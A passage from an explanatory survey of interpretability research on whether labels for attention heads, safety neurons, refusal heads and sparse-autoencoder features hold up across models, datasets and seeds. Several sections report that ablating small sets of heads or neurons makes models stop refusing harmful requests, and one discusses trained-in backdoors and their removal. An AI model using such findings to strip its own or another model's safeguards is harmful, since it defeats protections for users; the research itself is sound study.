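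Model families also differ in how much different tasks depend on the same heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines heads that help a model recognize which kind of answer a prompt calls for. In three Llama models, ablating heads found with a dataset of film reviews brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets and lowered it less on two more. In Yi-34B, accuracy hardly changed on one of the first three datasets and fell sharply on one of the other two. The pattern in two Qwen models resembled Llama's, but the effects were weaker.

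### Retrieval in several languages

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* repeats the hidden-sentence test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. The table shows how many retrieval heads were common to all five languages. Its percentages are overlaps as defined earlier, but calculated across five lists instead of two.

| Model | Heads that retrieve in any language | In all five | In only one |
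|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 of 784 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 of 1,024 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 212 of 1,024 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

These overlaps are far above chance, which would be well under 1%. The label "retrieval head" therefore holds up well when prompts are translated, though less so in Phi-3.5, where a fifth of the heads retrieved only in English. The study links more sharing of heads across languages to more multilingual training data, but three models are too few to establish this.

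The study also counts any head with a score of 0.01 or more as a retrieval head, a threshold ten times lower than Wu and colleagues used. This is probably the main reason it puts 18% to 26% of heads in that class, rather than 3% to 6%. Two researchers who used these different thresholds could agree on every head's score and still disagree about most of the labels.

A variant of the test, in which the model read a long English text but had to answer in another language, such as German, identified a different group of heads. A head scored when it attended to the English word corresponding to the German word the model was writing. The study calls these retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, zero to six of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads, depending on the language.

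The researchers then masked 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on multiple-choice reasoning, with question and answer in the same language:

| Heads masked | Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Random | 36.1% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 28.8% | 12.1% |
| Retrieval-transition | 17.9% | 8.6% |

The retrieval-transition heads mattered more on average, although the task required no translation. According to the study, this is because the models reason partly in an internal representation close to English and need these heads to convert it into the output language. The heads might also do something more general that the translation test picks up. For Chinese questions in Llama 3.1 8B, masking ordinary retrieval heads did more damage.

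### Models with a common ancestor

Many models with different names are versions of the same base model that developers have trained further on conversations, long texts or specialized data. These versions inherit the order of the base model's heads along with its weights, so a head in one version corresponds to the head with the same number in another.

Wu and colleagues' 2025 version of the retrieval head study shows the difference. They correlated the retrieval scores of heads with the same number in different models:

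| Pair | Relation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its long-text version | Same base | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version | Same base | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral probably grew out of Mistral | 0.91 |
| Any two models from different families | Separate training | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The high correlations are good evidence that further training left the retrieval heads mostly in place. Wu and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlations between families to their distinct pretraining. But because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, two families could retrieve information in the same way and still show no correlation.

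*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) also found that matching heads by number works across versions of a model fine-tuned on different datasets. Matching numbers can also reveal that models share an ancestor. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) identifies important image-retrieval heads in two InternVL3.5 models and two Qwen3-VL models, and 23 of these heads have the same layer and number in all four. Separately trained models would almost never share so many head positions, so the four probably inherited these heads from related language models. The two families therefore shouldn't count as having developed the same heads independently.

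An inherited head can still change its function. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. The model's margin between the two names rose from about 3.5 to 11.6 after three passes through the data, and to 26.8 after 100. The circuit kept its original heads and classes, but name mover 9.9, for example, paid less attention to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly.

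New heads also joined the existing classes, and some heads changed class. Head 10.10, a backup name mover in the original model, began to behave like a regular name mover, and its contribution to the right name's score rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which work against the right answer, also became stronger. After three passes, the original circuit on its own came within 2.2 of the new circuit's margin of 11.5, so the old labels still covered most of what the model did.

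Chhabra and colleagues then trained the model on corrupted sentences, with a random name in place of the right one. After three passes, the model gave "Mary" a score of 21.7 in a typical sentence, hardly more than the 21.4 it gave "Elizabeth", a name that wasn't in the text. The name movers could no longer copy the right name. The researchers found damage in the existing heads but no new mechanism that suppressed the task. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms came back after a few passes.

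Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small was still a name mover after the first kind of training but not after the second, so a fine-tuned model doesn't always keep the labels of the model it came from. Both cases are extreme, because the training used only sentences for the labeled task. Ordinary fine-tuning probably changes such heads less, as the retrieval scores suggest. But fine-tuning that targets a behavior is the kind most likely to invalidate labels for the heads that produce it.

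### When the same score picks out heads in every model

For unrelated models, researchers have to search for the heads in each model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does this with a copying task, first in GPT-2 small and then in DistilGPT2. The second search selected heads with different numbers, but they again mattered more than the control heads. The paper describes this as a replication of the procedure, not as evidence that the same head has the same role in both models.

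This is a useful distinction because a ranking always has a top 2%, whether or not the model has any heads that specialize in the behavior. Finding "the retrieval heads" of another model means little until we know how high they score and what happens without them. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a suitable control for the second question. It removes the selected heads, then removes equally many random heads from each of the same layers, and calculates

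additional damage = average score without the random heads − score without the selected heads

If the result is close to zero, the label may describe the heads' behavior correctly, but it gives no reason to think the model depends on those heads more than on others.

The same search can pass this kind of test in one model and fail it in another. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the outputs of attention heads in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models to distinguish eight functions, such as retrieval, logic and calculation. They then suppressed the heads that contributed most to recognizing each function and measured the share of answers that stayed acceptable. For retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B, 8% stayed acceptable when the selected heads were suppressed, compared with 85% when random heads were. For calculation in Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 80% and 70%,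 so the supposed "math heads" mattered less than a random selection.

An attention pattern can also recur in every model without being important in any of them. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as AAABAAA, which the model should continue with B. Within each model, they grouped heads by where the heads attend. All 17 models had a group that attends mainly to the odd one out, here the B. They call these novelty heads and make clear that the name describes attention, not an established function.

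Removing heads in order of their similarity to the novelty pattern was never more than 0.3 percentage points worse than removing random heads, and was often less harmful. By contrast, removing the top 12.5% of heads by function vector score lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing random ones. About 47% of all heads have the novelty pattern by the study's threshold, so finding some in every model isn't surprising.

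The 17 models provide fewer than 17 independent tests. Most are base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models, and one is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. A head that formed once, during the original model's training, can appear in every model derived from it.

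## Safety heads, neurons and layers found with different datasets

Researchers usually look for the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests by scoring each weight, neuron, head or layer by its importance on a dataset of such requests. They call the highest-scoring parts a safety region. The name suggests that another dataset of harmful requests would lead to the same region. If so, developers could freeze that region to keep later training from damaging the model's safety.

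Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They propose three criteria for a safety region:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions.
- **Locality:** changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if each covers a different kind of harm.

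Most earlier studies had checked the first two criteria to some extent. Li and colleagues therefore concentrated on the third.

### Four methods and ten datasets

The four methods they compared look for regions of very different sizes, from single weights to whole layers.

1. SNIP and Wanda, two scores that one earlier study used side by side, rate individual weights. SNIP measures how much a weight affects the model's loss when the correct answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Wanda measures how much the weight affects the output. The region consists of a fixed share of each weight matrix, such as the top 1%.
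2. SafeNeuron rates whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, which it calls neurons. It removes one and measures how far the model's internal representation of a harmful request moves. For every request it keeps the top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in each matrix, and the region consists of those that make the list consistently across the dataset.
3. NLSR works with LoRA weights, two small matrices that developers train on top of a frozen model. It produces an especially safe version of the model this way, simplifies the two matrices and keeps the 20% of entries with the largest values.
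4. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model, in two stages described below.

Li and colleagues used ten datasets for each of four methods: SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR. Every dataset covered many kinds of harm. One came from the study that introduced the method, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR.

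They also ran each method on ordinary, harmless instructions and removed from every safety region any parts that were important for those too. The table shows the overlap across all ten datasets before and after this step. The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs.

| Method | Unit | Ten-way overlap | After removing parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
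| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA weights | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral 7B | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to a dataset rather than a universal safety mechanism. The overlaps are still far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights.

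NLSR's results are the hardest to interpret. It trains new weights for each dataset, so its regions come from ten training runs rather than one fixed model. Different pairs of LoRA matrices can also produce the same change to a model, so low overlap between the runs' matrix entries doesn't necessarily mean that the runs changed the model differently.

### How low is an overlap of 0.6?

Ten-way overlap is a very strict measure. Suppose that a model has exactly 100 safety components, and that a method finds each of them with probability 0.95 on any one dataset and never picks anything else. If the misses are independent, then

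overlap of ten lists = 0.95¹⁰ / (1 − 0.05¹⁰) ≈ 0.60

overlap of two lists = 0.95² / (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.90

The numerator of each fraction is the chance that a component is on every list, and the denominator is the chance that it is on at least one. So an almost perfect method would score 0.60 in this test, within the range for Wanda and SafeNeuron.

Methods that select a fixed number of components would score even lower, because they replace every true component they miss with a wrong one. If each list contains 95 of the 100 true components and 5 wrong ones, and the wrong ones are different every time, two lists overlap by 0.82 and ten lists by only 0.40, which is about what SNIP scored. Nobody knows which weights are the true ones, so this doesn't show that SNIP is 95% accurate. But it does show that any two lists can mostly agree even when the ten-way overlap is only 0.40.

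For SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time, counting only neurons that ordinary tasks don't use. The overlap of all ten lists of neurons was 0.19. Adding the last list lowered the overlap by 3.3% when that list came from PKU-SafeRLHF, like the eight before it, and by 23.7% when it came from the original study's dataset.

The 3.3% drop doesn't fit the simple example. If every neuron had the same chance of being missed, an overlap of 0.19 after ten lists would require a detection rate of about 0.85, and the tenth list would have lowered the overlap by about 15%. It seems more likely that some neurons appear on nearly every list and others on only some.

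The large drop means that this stable core depends on where the requests come from. Without the list from the original dataset, the nine lists from PKU-SafeRLHF had a calculated overlap of about 0.25. In the pairwise comparisons, every pair that included the original dataset had an overlap at least 0.10 lower than any other pair, even though that dataset's requests differed only slightly in topic by the study's measure.

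The smaller comparisons suggest that SafeNeuron finds a fairly stable core of neurons for requests from one source, which isn't clear from the ten-way figure alone. They don't support the stronger claim that the region is the same for every safety dataset, because changing the source once shrank the core noticeably.

*NeST* (2026) reports much better agreement for another kind of safety neuron, which it finds by training a classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests. With two sets of harmful requests, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 90% in most models, though the harmless requests stayed the same, which probably raised the overlap. When only the classifier's random seed changed, the overlap averaged 76.8%, and *NeST* attributes the difference mainly to neurons close to the cutoff.

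The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. In the example with 100 components, a pairwise overlap of 0.90 corresponds to a ten-way overlap of 0.60, and a pairwise overlap of 0.77 corresponds to a ten-way overlap of only about 0.25. *NeST* might have reported figures similar to Li and colleagues' if it had compared ten datasets.

### What is stable is mostly not specific to safety

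The fall in overlap after removing parts that ordinary tasks use is harder to explain away. For SafeNeuron on Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Before the removal, 62 of every 100 neurons on any of the ten lists were on all ten. Reducing the overlap to 0.16 requires removing at least 55 of these 62, which leaves 7 out of 45, because removing any of the other neurons would only raise the overlap. So at least 55 of the 62 neurons that SafeNeuron found with every dataset, almost nine in ten, were also important for ordinary instructions. The same calculation gives more than 80% for the other three models.

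A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so we would expect some neurons to be on both lists, and these may well contribute to refusals. But the name "safety neuron" suggests a neuron that is important only for harmful requests, and the neurons that fit this description are the ones that change most from dataset to dataset.

The choice of cutoff can't account for much of the fall in overlap. With SNIP on Llama 2 7B, the overlap of the top 1% of weights was 0.29. It fell to 0.20 when Li and colleagues removed the top 1% of weights for ordinary tasks, and to 0.17 when they removed the top 9% instead. They used only one collection of ordinary instructions, though, and a different one might give other results.

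Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found the same entanglement in the model's behavior. They selected neurons that were more active when a harmful request was worded so that the model was sure to refuse it. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3% on average, while switching off random neurons lowered it slightly. Switching off the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on math problems by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. By Li and colleagues' standard, these neurons meet the reliability criterion but not the locality criterion.

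### One kind of harm at a time

Mixing many kinds of harm in one dataset can hide differences between them, so Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single category. They used five categories for SNIP and Wanda, including drugs, cybercrime and human trafficking, and twelve for SafeNeuron. They didn't have enough examples to do the same for NLSR.

The overlap between regions now varied more from one pair of datasets to another. For SNIP and Wanda, it tended to be higher when the requests in the two datasets were more similar in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

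A weight that SNIP selects for requests about drugs may thus have as much to do with drugs as with refusing. The evidence is limited, because five categories give only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama 2 7B weren't statistically significant. SafeNeuron's low correlations suggest that its neurons depend less on the topic, but its regions could still differ for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the requests.

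### Safety layers without clear borders

SafeLayer's first stage gave consistent results across datasets. It compares the model's representations of pairs of requests at every layer. In the first few layers, a harmless and a harmful request are about as similar as two harmless ones. In the middle layers, harmful requests become less similar to harmless ones, and in later layers the gap levels off. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in all four models they tested, at closely corresponding positions, with the original dataset and nine new ones.

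The second stage is meant to locate the safety layers exactly. It uses harmless questions that models sometimes refuse because they sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The researcher multiplies the weights in a range of layers by a constant, counts the refusals and extends the range one layer at a time. The number of refusals should be highest when the range covers exactly the safety layers, or lowest if the constant is below 1.

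Li and colleagues could not reproduce this result. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they tried both keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. For Llama 2, neither method matched the published number of refusals, even for the unmodified model.

When the search was repeated with two new sets of questions, the number of refusals in Llama 2 now peaked several times, including for ranges ending at layers 16 and 29. In Llama 3 the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve was too smooth to identify a border, and Phi-3's had no clear minimum on the new questions.

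The description "the layers where harmful and harmless requests separate" therefore held up when the dataset changed, but a statement like "the safety layers end at layer 16" did not. The first is also a weaker claim because, as with linear probes, a difference in representations doesn't show that these layers determine whether the model refuses.

Li and colleagues did not test whether regions found with different datasets have the same effect on the model. The regions could differ and still work about equally well, as the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues did. Li and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency, not as a refutation of their demonstrated effectiveness in particular settings.

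### Two ways of removing a head

For attention heads, the ablation method can matter even more than the dataset. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored each head by how much removing it changed the model's representations of a set of harmful requests. They removed a head either by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens or by shrinking its output to almost nothing.

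In Llama 2 7B Chat, the two methods' ten top-scoring heads were almost entirely different. The first method's heads were more consistent across datasets. Removing them made the model refuse harmful requests much less often, but removing the second method's heads had little effect when the researchers selected those heads for a whole dataset.

Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads matter because they extract important information from the request. They suggest that the second method misses some safety heads because the rest of the model makes up for the lost output, as in the self-repair experiments.

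A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an unusual mixture of them. The damage could come from this mixture rather than from the loss of the head's normal contribution. A high score under the first method would then show that the model is sensitive to disturbances from that head, which is less than the name "safety head" implies. Replacing the head's output with its output on another ordinary request would help to separate these explanations.

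The score also uses only harmful requests, so a head that matters for every kind of text could rank highly. Bair and colleagues had to leave such universal heads out of their lists. Zhou and colleagues checked for this afterward and found that removing the safety heads reduced performance only slightly on five general benchmarks. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) includes a check in the search itself. It applies a similar score to models that process images and text, then drops every head that is also among the most important for harmless questions.

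### Safety heads that predate safety training

Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B Chat with Vicuna 7B, which other developers trained from the same base model. The two models' top-ten lists overlapped considerably, whichever way the researchers removed heads. This agrees with the results for retrieval heads in models with a common ancestor.

A second experiment suggests that much of the heads' function comes from the base model. When Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model and kept all its other weights, the mixed model was almost as safe as the original chat model. The heads may already have picked out information about the request before safety training, and the chat model's other parts then learned to use that information for refusing. If so, "safety head" describes how the chat model uses the head's output, and the label wouldn't fit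 the same head in the base model.

Only a few heads had much effect on safety in these experiments. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes training meant to spread that effect across more heads.

### What counts as a refusal head

Later studies give similar names to heads selected in quite different ways. Yan and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. With reasoning switched off, the prompt contains an empty section where the reasoning would go. They call a head a refusal attention head if it focuses on this empty section when the model starts to answer a harmful request.

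Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied models that often recognize a harmful request in their reasoning and then answer it anyway. A probe trained to predict refusals gave high scores during most of the reasoning, but the score fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They passed each head's output at that point through the probe and called the heads that lowered the score "refusal suppression heads". Ablating a small set of these heads made poorly aligned models give harmful answers less often.

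*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) scored heads by how much they write along the refusal direction, which separates refused requests from answered ones.

| Study | Which heads qualify | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Removing the head changes how the model represents harmful requests | Few heads, with the most influential one in an early layer |
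| *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* | A similar test, without heads that matter for harmless questions | Mostly early layers |
| Yan and colleagues | The head attends to the empty reasoning section | Mostly lower layers |
| Yin and colleagues | The head's output lowers a refusal probe's score | Few heads, in deeper layers |
| Reblitz-Richardson | The head writes along the refusal direction | Layers 11 to 16, with 67 heads needed for 80% of the total |

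Part of the disagreement about location probably comes from different definitions of a safety head. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the last layer, so a head scores strongly only if it writes directly in the direction the probe reads there. An early head that detects a dangerous word and passes this information to later heads could be essential for refusing and still score close to zero. Zhou and colleagues removed heads, which also captures such indirect effects and so can find early heads that the probe would miss.

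These studies may therefore have found different steps of one process, in which early heads gather information about the request and later heads turn it into a refusal or work against one. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models. Applying all the definitions to the same model would show how much the lists overlap.

The definitions also lead to different views of whether refusal depends on a few heads or many. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that a minority of heads is critical, whereas Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the 67 heads are "not a sparse safety-head circuit". Both could be right if many heads each write a little of the refusal signal but all depend on information from a few earlier heads.

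"Refusal head" may be a better name for some "safety heads". Models also refuse when they don't know the answer, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write along a direction common to both kinds of refusal. In all three models tested, removing the top five such heads weakened the signal along this direction more than removing random heads did, and patching them into other prompts strengthened it. The paper notes that this doesn't establish a complete circuit. But a researcher who used only harmful requests could have labeled the same heads "safety heads" and missed their connection with other refusals.

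### Would a better search find a stable circuit?

The disagreement could be a fault of the search methods, as Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSeek*. They say that scoring components one at a time is unreliable and finds isolated pieces of a mechanism, so they search for the whole circuit at once. Their method gives every head and neuron a switch and adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent. It looks for a small part of the model that refuses harmful requests and a large part that keeps the other abilities but no longer refuses, and it penalizes overlap between them.

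Yu and colleagues first tried this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer or attacker trains into a model and that a secret trigger sets off. Backdoors are a useful test because the researchers had trained them into the model themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 0.42% of the neurons stopped one backdoor almost completely, including on a second dataset, and changed scores on three general benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

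For safety in the same model, the search selected 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Without them, the model lost most of its ability to refuse, on requests from the dataset used for the search and on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Its scores on the general benchmarks fell by 1.8 to 5.5 points. These results are good evidence of reliability and fairly good evidence of locality.

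Yu and colleagues tested one circuit's effect using a second dataset, but they don't report repeating the search with that dataset, or from another random seed, and comparing the circuits. Their result therefore isn't evidence of convergent identifiability, meaning that separate searches find the same circuit.

Their own results suggest that the circuit isn't unique. When they let the search choose only neurons (which in this method include single units inside the attention layers), 0.32% of them were enough, and removing these affected refusals about as much as removing the mixed circuit. When they let it choose only whole heads, it selected 8.89% of them, nearly three times as many as in the mixed circuit, and removing these had a weaker effect. So which heads belong to "the safety circuit" depends on the kinds of parts the search is allowed to select.

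In Llama 3.1 8B, the small part that is supposed to refuse by itself consists of 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. It has fewer heads but more neurons than the set whose removal stops the refusals, so neither can contain the other. Yu and colleagues report that this small part gave no harmful answers on either dataset. However, a network with so few working parts could also avoid harmful answers by producing nonsense. They noticed this problem in another experiment, where the rate of triggered backdoors was low because the whole model had stopped working.

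Yu and colleagues also tested whether the circuit could help protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on helpful answers but excluded the safety circuit from training. The share of harmless answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 93.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 89.8%. To credit the circuit with this difference, one would have to show that safety falls more when a random set of heads and neurons of the same size is excluded instead.

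## Naming directions and learned features instead

Dozens of heads write along the refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson studied in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. No short name fits all of these heads, but a researcher can name the direction because it is a single object. Its label might also last longer than a label for a head, because the direction could stay the same when different heads write along it.

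### A difference of two averages

To find a direction, researchers usually start with two sets of prompts, A with some property and B without it. They run the model on both sets, record the residual stream x at one layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

d = (average of x over A) − (average of x over B)

This difference of means, d, points from the mean activation for B to the mean activation for A. Researchers often test its name by steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model runs. If the name is right, the output should change to match it.

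The result depends on B as much as on A. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and favorable film reviews average (4, 1). If hostile reviews average (1, 2), then d = (3, −1). If the researcher instead uses neutral plot summaries, which average (2, 0), then d = (2, 1). A researcher could reasonably call either the "praise direction", but their cosine similarity is only 0.71. Any other average difference between the sets also ends up in d. If comedies are more common among the favorable reviews than in the other set, the praise direction is partly a comedy direction.

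### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A difference of means requires the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a long list of directions, which researchers name afterward. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations, while the language model itself stays fixed:

z = f(Wₑ x + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder turns the activation x into z, a much longer list of feature activations. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers. The function f makes most entries of z zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as x̂ by adding up a few columns of the matrix W_d, each multiplied by its entry in z. Each column is a direction, which researchers call a feature.

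In the standard version, training adjusts both matrices and both vectors b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Researchers name features the way they name neurons, after the text that activates them most.

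Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss will use the same concepts as the language model. If so, an SAE trained from different random initial weights should learn the same features.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the SAE's seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

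Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared between SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, but only 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement.

The features that didn't recur often looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and their average similarity was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

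These experiments correspond to repeating a circuit analysis on the same model, not to retraining the model. A second circuit analysis can at least examine the same attention heads, since they are already part of the model. SAE features come from training the SAE, which adds a source of randomness that labels for heads don't have.

The type of SAE matters a great deal. Paulo and Belrose found that the standard version was more stable than TopK, and they cite earlier studies in which more than 90% of features recurred in smaller, standard SAEs for GPT-2. The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one TopK-like SAE in Gemma 2 2B, they found these shares of features that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's definition:

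| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also a similarity of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The SAEs rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference long before they had the same features, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stopped changing. Finding the same partner for a feature isn't enough to support a label either. In another SAE, one moderately similar pair matched a feature for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also give two examples of partners with the same feature number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights, so agreement across seeds could be even lower.

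### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one SAE had a match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results is probably because these SAEs were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

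The model's predictions also depended mostly on the stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features from the rebuilt activations, the model predicted text only slightly worse, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

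The researchers suggest that many unstable features are different ways to divide up the same region of activation space. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, we can reach any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two of them. If we turn all three by 60 degrees, they work just as well, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. Two SAEs that had learned these two sets would share no features by the usual threshold, although both would describe the plane perfectly.

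In support of this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as its own. They also built artificial data in which some true features were crowded into a plane, and those were the features that SAEs failed to recover consistently. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

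Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't make the labels reliable. The region that the unstable features share has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, which is far too large to have a meaning we could name. More training didn't solve the problem either, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The standard SAE had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK at similar sparsity.

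A more practical remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features and tuned them briefly. These SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed activations almost as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for circuits.

### Good descriptions of an untrained network

A feature with a convincing description may still reveal little about what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They scored automatically generated descriptions of a sample of features from each SAE.

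In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models. But not every network scored well. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which tokens it received. An SAE can find a feature for the percent sign in such a network, and the label "percent sign" is then accurate, though it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which fits this explanation. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the random models showed no such change.

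Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but argue that the average description score can't show it. Stability across seeds distinguishes the two better. Gerasimov and colleagues found a large group of features that recurred across seeds when GPT-2 was trained. This group mostly disappeared when GPT-2 had random weights, although the descriptions could still score well.

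Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, every feature had to stay close to its random starting direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. SAEs with such restrictions scored close to fully trained ones on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behavior. They had noticed that features often stay near their starting points even without the restriction. If an SAE can do well with features that stay near their starting points, it is less surprising that SAEs with different starting points end up with different features.

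They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those features were among the most common. So if an SAE has no feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept, particularly if it is rare.

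### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal directions are the best test of the difference-of-means method, because researchers have computed them for many kinds of request and several models. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

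Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven such directions in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some were for harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were for requests that a model might decline for other reasons, for example because they are incomplete, require an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person.

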